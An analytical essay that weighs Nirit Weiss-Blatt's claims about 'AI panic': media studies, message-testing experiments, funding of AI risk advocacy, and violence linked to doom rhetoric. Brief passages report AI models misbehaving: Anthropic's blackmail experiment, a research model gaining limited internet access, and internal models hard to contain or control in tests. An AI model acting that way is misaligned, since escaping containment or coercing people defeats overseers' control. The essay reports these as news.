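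In May 2026 Weiss-Blatt reviewed ten such studies in a newsletter article, *What 10 Studies Reveal About AI Panic in the Media*. According to the summary in *AI PANIC*, Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, the article argued that the studies miss an organised effort by online creators and influencers. That is a fair objection to research built on newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects for AI safety content in about a year, and that its application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month. But the videos don't always discuss the direst forecasts. Some explain how researchers measure AI progress or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly. If much of the panic is on YouTube, that also weakens the case that newspapers are responsible for it.

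The typical article about AI in a large newspaper is probably still about a product, a company or a present use of the technology, so the claim that fear dominates AI news is too strong on present evidence. However, headlines became more anxious after ChatGPT, and the extinction warnings of 2023 received enormous attention.

### Do the warnings work?

Despite the publicity, few people seem to be seriously worried about extinction by AI. More than a year after *TIME*'s "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British respondents to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. It estimated that 9 percent of adults would name AI, compared with 10 percent for natural disasters, 37 percent for pandemics, 42 percent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 58 percent for climate change. According to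 PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found that extremely negative expectations were not the norm in a representative online sample in the United States, and that people were generally positive about AI's effect on their lives.

Several experiments have found that the warnings affect people who read them, which is compatible with low concern in the population as a whole.

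The largest study is by Hoes and Gilardi, who showed different stories about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, in Neuroscience News, reports that stories of catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about present harms such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. The stories did not reduce that worry, so readers could worry about both, at least in this experiment. This result bears on a common objection, which Nielsen attributes to Weiss-Blatt among others, that extinction coverage diverts attention from discrimination and other current problems.

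In a second experiment, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI risks. Every story increased concern, and stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than statistics did. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

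*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a far bigger shift among people who attended a Harvard book talk followed by a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent, and those who knew least about the subject shifted most. But the audience was hardly a cross-section of the public, since its members chose to attend and their median estimate was already 50 percent beforehand.

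Other warnings have little effect on opinion. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told survey respondents that "transformative AI" might arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the nearer dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. A review of the wider research, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), reports that following AI news can produce both trust and fear in the same person, and that people who understand AI less are more easily swayed by negative framing.

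### The mobilisation study

In spring 2026, Weiss-Blatt covered a new study, *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, under the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". The study was by Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group said most people already told pollsters they were worried about AI but few did anything about it. It proposed to test which harms would move them to act and to give AI safety campaigners evidence they could use.

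The finished trial was preregistered and had 3,467 British participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a top score of 100 for environmental damage, followed by 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction, which came last. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative, so 14 would not mean that 14 percent of readers were moved. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

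The result is credible partly because it was unwelcome to many of the people it was meant to help. It also agrees with an earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between an extinction story and their own lives.

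Weiss-Blatt's headline nevertheless makes two claims, and the study supports only one of them. It measured whether people would act, and they mostly would not act on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that the warnings do concern people, which is a separate matter. Concern and willingness to act can differ widely. For example, job losses are often the first harm people mention in surveys, but they scored well below environmental damage when people were asked what they would do.

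The AI researcher Andrew Ng, crediting Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, drew a similar lesson in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He wrote that the extinction argument had "largely failed" and predicted a flood of messages about warfare and the environment instead. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI.

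If doomsday warnings leave the public unmoved, they cannot explain much of the public's considerable distrust of AI, which is a problem for Weiss-Blatt's argument. Most British people expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, according to a King's College London survey reported in Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. It also compares two campaigns from early 2026. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest ever, in London. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures against a proposed data centre and stopped it.

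A more defensible version of Weiss-Blatt's argument is that the warnings work on politicians. The same essay credits a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures. Legislators could change their minds while public opinion stayed the same. This version is compatible with the message tests, but it no longer includes the claim that the public is panicked.

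### Had the panic peaked?

In December 2024, Weiss-Blatt concluded that "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down" that year. The evidence in Techdirt's *2024* was almost entirely political. Gabriele Mazzini, an architect of the European Union's AI Act, had said that its regulatory bar was perhaps too high. California's governor had vetoed SB-1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for certain harms. Donald Trump's incoming appointees seemed less receptive to talk of doom. Weiss-Blatt offered no article counts or polling, and one reader commented that, if anything, the panic was higher than before. Weiss-Blatt did not declare the matter closed either, writing that the cycle was "not yet at the point of reckoning".

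The judgement proved rather accurate for the next year or so. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. European lawmakers delayed and trimmed parts of the AI Act, and a British AI bill stalled.

By the summer of 2026, public concern about AI was rising. Tal Shahaf's *The great nightmare of the AI age begins to come true* (2026), a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, described growing protests and fears of losing control of AI around the world. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported a surge of public attention. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade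 above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. Maariv's *One warning was enough*, also in Hebrew, described how fear of AI was spreading among Americans from the industry into everyday conversation, but noted that experts still considered extinction a minority view.

Much of the autumn's AI news reported actual events. In *Anthropic revealed*, Daniel Edelson (2026) reported for ynet that Anthropic had disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for dangerous biological research. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Later that month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models that were hard to contain or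 control in tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

There were also reassuring stories. In mid-September, Kempinski (2026) interviewed Uzi Haddad of the Jerusalem College of Technology for *Israeli AI expert shatters scariest doomsday scenarios*. Haddad thought the greater danger was that people would come to depend on AI and lose the ability to think for themselves.

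If Weiss-Blatt meant that alarm had peaked for good, the autumn of 2026 proved that wrong. But Weiss-Blatt uses "AI panic" to mean alarm that goes beyond the evidence, and some of the autumn's alarm did not. OpenAI's pause was costly, and the company had strong reasons to keep training. The employees' fears are weaker evidence, since their colleagues disagreed and outsiders could not inspect the models. Coxon's warning of extinction is still a forecast, even though Coxon works at Anthropic.

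Coverage that autumn also fits Nielsen's account of the press better than it fits the Techlash filter. Reporters followed the industry's lead, as they had in Britain in 2018, and by then part of the industry was frightened. In several of the biggest stories, reporters who took Weiss-Blatt's advice and asked who was giving the warning would have found that it came from people who worked for the companies building the models or had just left them.

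## The money behind AI risk advocacy and what it can explain

Weiss-Blatt attributes the prominence of extinction warnings to money. In the December 2024 review for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt described "a top-down movement heavily funded by a few" effective altruist billionaires, and named three. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives through Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker he funds with Cari Tuna, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave through its Future Fund until FTX went bankrupt, and was later convicted of fraud.

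Hardly anyone disputes that a funding network behind AI risk advocacy exists. In their scholarly chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff call it a "philanthropic ecosystem". People disagree about how large the network is and what its money has achieved.

### From $500 million to $1.6 billion

Weiss-Blatt's first total for AI risk funding, published by Techdirt in December 2023, was half a billion dollars since 2014. She drew the total from funders' websites and public donation databases, and left out grants for nearer-term problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs. The psychologist Steven Pinker said the same money could have saved 100,000 lives if spent on fighting malaria.

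Three months later, Bordelon (2024) revealed in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), with around two dozen employees, had received more than half a billion dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who gave it Shiba Inu tokens in 2021. In a post on X, saved on the bookmarking page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that two summaries of the funding, which gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, had missed this gift. She corrected the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

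By December 2024 the total was $1.6 billion. Weiss-Blatt did not print the sum, but an endnote mentions the FLI money and a new figure for Open Philanthropy, $780 million in place of $735 million. With those numbers it is possible to rebuild the total:

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| The larger existing summary | $883 million |
| Increase in the Open Philanthropy figure | $45 million |
| FLI's cryptocurrency gift | $665 million |
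| Total | $1,593 million |

This works only if the $883 million already contained the older Open Philanthropy figure, which seems likely.

The table misleadingly adds grants to the paper value of a gift. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions in 2021 and lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year and another $90 million the next. Those losses were presumably on the donated tokens, in which case about a third of the gift never became usable money.

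FLI also reported $379 million of expenses in 2022, which left it with under $12 million. Much of the $379 million was probably a transfer rather than ordinary spending. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, and InfluenceWatch, which profiles advocacy groups, says that part made up most of what the institute received. In 2025 nearly all of FLI's income, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes FLI's executive director.

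FLI spent about $50 million in total across 2021, 2023 and 2024, then $46.2 million in 2025 alone. An endowment gives an organisation power even before it is spent, but the money FLI kept in its endowment in 2023 did not pay for that year's headlines.

Buterin's gift is also about two fifths of the $1.6 billion, but he is not one of the three donors Weiss-Blatt named in that article. FLI says he has no role in its decisions. Tallinn takes part in them as one of its five directors.

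The Open Philanthropy figure depends on what counts as AI risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the grantmaker's funding for AI safety research at $336 million, less than half of Weiss-Blatt's figure. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, traces the $336 million to an analysis on the forum LessWrong, which put it at about 12 percent of everything Open Philanthropy had given. Weiss-Blatt also counted two broader grant categories, "Global Catastrophic Risks" and the capacity building that goes with it. Including capacity building is defensible because it brings people into the field, but not all catastrophic risks involve AI.

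Without the FLI gift, the rebuilt total is $928 million. With the narrower Open Philanthropy figure, it is about $480 million, close to Weiss-Blatt's original figure. The amount spent by the end of 2024 was therefore probably between half a billion and a billion dollars, which is still a large sum for a small field.

Much of the money funded work other than persuasion. Longterm Wiki records $28 million in technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, 68 percent of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million for marketing and communications. Weiss-Blatt's argument depends on how much the whole network spent on media work and lobbying, but nobody seems to have published that total.

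Later totals are bigger and harder to interpret. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article about a Bull Moose Project report, which said a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The same article put donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy called the article deceptive. If the 12 percent for Open Philanthropy is typical, any total that includes all of a donor's giving will greatly exaggerate the AI part.

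### What the money bought

Weiss-Blatt's best example is probably the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. By Weiss-Blatt's account, Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90 percent of the center's funds. The one-sentence statement made front pages around the world, but Open Philanthropy was not paying the company heads who signed it.

Some grants paid for communication directly. FLI gave $500,000 to Tristan Harris's Center for Humane Technology for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt reasonably objects when a film presents Harris as standing midway between the camps without mentioning the grant. Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to another channel, Rational Animations. Rational Animations said it had discussed with the funder how a video works better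 if viewers can easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole". The three grants come to $12.3 million, less than 1 percent of the $1.6 billion. There must be other grants like these, but the $1.6 billion total is a poor guide to how much publicity the donors bought.

Weiss-Blatt also wrote two articles about message testing by two groups, in which campaigners try out wordings on survey respondents. Ben's Bites, an AI newsletter, summarised the charge as manipulating public opinion to bring a fringe idea into the mainstream. One group, the Existential Risk Observatory, measured people's concern on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after they saw news items about AI, and its researchers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The other, the Campaign for AI Safety, was tiny. Its organiser, Nik, reported on the same forum that the account held $2,073.24 and that the group was running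 a test advertisement on local radio in Cairns, Australia. Political campaigns routinely test messages, and these two groups did it openly. The testing does show that they chose words for their effect, which is a fair reason to read those words with care.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters placed at outlets such as Bloomberg, *TIME*, *The Guardian* and NBC News. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that the programme grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor, and FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Cillian Crosson, who runs the center, replied that it "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that the fellows and newsrooms have complete autonomy.

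Even if that is true, donors can still have influence, because they help decide which subjects get a reporter. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. But the fellows' stories don't fit well with a campaign about extinction. The Examiner's list of their subjects includes deepfakes, data security, chatbots and self-harm, cheating, and the energy use of data centres. Only one subject on the list, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the extinction argument. Several of the others are current problems that Weiss-Blatt has asked the press to cover.

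The 2026 influencer campaigns are the clearest evidence that money buys an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course for online creators, required participants to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's impact on society. FLI's "Protect What's Human" campaign had $8 million in advertising, according to *Strange Bedfellows* (2026).

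Sponsored creators did not always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who did the sponsored SciShow post, told the Inquirer he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Creators also have their own reasons to exaggerate. Drew Spartz makes videos about AI safety, and one about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped. After he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", citing a detail in the company's paper, the video reached 10 million views.

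Most of the influencer work in these campaigns came after the alarm of 2023, so it cannot have caused that alarm. The Inquirer describes the campaigns as a change of strategy, after a decade in which donors had mostly paid to persuade elite institutions.

### The bait-and-switch charge

Weiss-Blatt made a more serious accusation in *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, published in Techdirt in April 2024. She claimed that effective altruism had presented itself as a way to help the world's poor, while its founders had planned "from day one" to mislead donors and recruits and move them on to AI. She relied on years of posts from the movement's own forums and on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, which distinguishes a public-facing movement concerned with poverty from a core concerned with existential risk.

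Some of the posts are damaging. In 2011 a high-school student remarked on a forum that a career-advice group always seemed to talk about "lives saved". An influential member replied that this was exactly right for the group's public face, and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only to the extent that it brought more people to "the actual plot". The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, agreed in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Several members complained of having felt deceived.

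Other posts are weaker evidence than Weiss-Blatt suggests. Will MacAskill, one of the founders, observed in 2012 that new members often start out focused on poverty and are then convinced by the arguments about existential risk. People persuaded by an argument have not been tricked. Yudkowsky and Alexander, who wrote two of the most quotable lines, are not among the four founders the article names. The posts show that influential people wanted to keep AI in the background, but not that the founders planned to deceive donors.

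The movement's leaders do not seem to have answered the article directly. The closest thing to a reply is a guide Weiss-Blatt quotes from 2019, five years before the article. It warned members that talking only about poverty could feel like a "bait and switch" and told them to mention a wide range of causes. Weiss-Blatt treats the guide as a sign of concern for appearances, but it also told members to stop doing what the article accuses them of.

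Open Philanthropy's budget also counts against the idea that the poverty work is only bait, since AI safety receives about an eighth of the money. The broader count of $780 million would raise that share to more than a quarter, which is still a minority.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the gap (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, *Fortune*).

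The two countries differ in many ways besides the size of Moskovitz's grants, including how freely people can criticise a national priority. Sacks also claimed more than the research he cited supports. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors, but that does not show that the money changed public opinion. The surveys and message tests already discussed suggest that extinction ranks low among most people's worries.

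Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential as well as "some unprecedented risks", and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a Substack on effective altruism, gave a fuller answer. He told *Fortune* that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks claimed, and that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses, which the billionaires talk about much less. He added that if wealthy people agree a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it".

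AI safety researchers otherwise seem to have largely ignored Weiss-Blatt in public, which is a pity, because Adelstein's last point deserves a longer argument. Whether AI could cause human extinction depends on facts about AI. A grant can put a claim on television, but it does not make the claim false or show that the person making it is insincere. Moskovitz signed the 2023 statement himself, and Yudkowsky was writing about the danger long before the large grants. It is at least as likely that belief in the argument led to the donations as the reverse.

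Funding can distort a debate even when everyone in it is honest. If donors support only researchers who are already worried about AI, they will publish more, and a reporter looking for an expert will find one of them first. Weiss-Blatt's work gives a reason to look for this selection effect. Demonstrating it would require a comparison, for example of the coverage by Tarbell fellows with that of colleagues on the same desks who cover AI without outside money.

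Much publicity also costs donors nothing. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic needed no advertising budget, yet Fortune (2026) judged that it had an effect that earlier departures and warnings had not.

### Industry money and fear as marketing

AI companies and their investors also pay for persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums for elections). Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it was set up partly to counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the PAC had about $51 million in hand that spring and had given $13 million to affiliated groups in the first quarter.

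Supporters of AI regulation have caught up in fundraising. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the pro-regulation group raised $20 million of that total in ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. The two sides' figures measure different things, cash in hand and money raised to date, so they don't show who is ahead. But they do make it hard to hold funding against only one side. Molly White, who tracks this spending in a newsletter, thinks the contest looks less like a policy debate than a tug-of-war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

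The donors also overlap with the industry, since Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Pirate Wires (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, estimated that shares already pledged to charity could bring philanthropy well over $100 billion once the big AI companies went public. If much of that goes to AI safety, wealth from the industry's success will fund warnings about its products.

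In April 2023 Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt that fear was part of OpenAI's marketing. Sam Altman, its chief executive, kept telling interviewers how frightening AI might become, and a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Weiss-Blatt took this reasoning from Joseph Bernstein, who had argued in 2019 that alarm over Facebook's power to manipulate voters helped the company sell advertisements. Weiss-Blatt thought worse of people for whom "AI panic is their product", and put Harris and Yudkowsky in that group.

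Kayser-Bril (2026) developed the idea in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argued that AI companies instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they build. He pointed out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and was pushing to weaken the AI Act within months.

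The sequence suggests a plan, but Kayser-Bril has no document showing that the companies had one, and says they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it. Weiss-Blatt's own evidence shows that Altman was already describing an AI attack as a popular doomsday scenario among his friends in 2016, years before ChatGPT. That looks more like an old worry than a sales pitch, though it could have become a sales pitch later.

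The marketing theory also fits 2026 worse than 2023. A company that profits from fear should welcome the people spreading it. But OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against them, and super PACs backed by OpenAI, Meta and others accused "doomers" of holding back American progress. Those PACs also claim that the regulation would favour Anthropic, so fear might still help one company against another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that safety advocates were not raising the alarm to help the labs, but he worried that many were "too cozy" with the companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

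Weiss-Blatt argues both that donors fund fear to restrain AI companies and that AI companies spread it to grow. These explanations are hard to combine. Both could be partly true of different people, but then the money involves two groups with opposite interests, and neither group's motives are much evidence of whether the warnings are right.

### Stop AI and the radicalisation claim

Weiss-Blatt's last charge is that talk of imminent extinction can push vulnerable people toward violence. The main example is Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All". In November 2025 one of its co-founders assaulted another member who had refused him access to the group's funds, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police and warned the AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The co-founder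 was still missing in early December, when Weiss-Blatt wrote about the case for Techdirt.

A year earlier, Weiss-Blatt had asked on Twitter whether the movement was creating the next Unabomber, after reading the co-founder's remark that getting arrested was nothing "if we're all gonna die". Another co-founder had written that many AI developers would be shot if people treated them in proportion to the danger they posed.

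A second case followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had written about existential risk on Substack and was carrying a list of AI executives' addresses. Weiss-Blatt writes in the opening of her newsletter article on the attack, as listed by Reletter, that he had posted in PauseAI's chat server in December that it was "time to actually act". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed the rhetoric.

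In both cases the men's stated reasons closely match the rhetoric, so it is hard to believe the rhetoric played no part. But we can't tell from two cases how large that part was, and the same warnings have reached many millions of people who harmed nobody. PauseAI and Stop AI both forbid violence. A warning of catastrophe could also drive someone to violence whether or not it is correct. Weiss-Blatt can fairly ask people who give such warnings to avoid overstating their certainty and to condemn violence without being prompted.

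Stop AI also doesn't fit well with the theory that donors are behind the panic. Weiss-Blatt reported that it had four full-time members and about 15 volunteers, was not a formal nonprofit, and lacked the billionaire funding that supports much of the field. Asked about its finances on Twitter, the group replied that it was very poor. The co-founder who disappeared had worked as a DoorDash driver and spent four months in a homeless shelter. The group's members may have picked up their ideas from better-funded organisations, but nobody was paying them to block OpenAI's doors.
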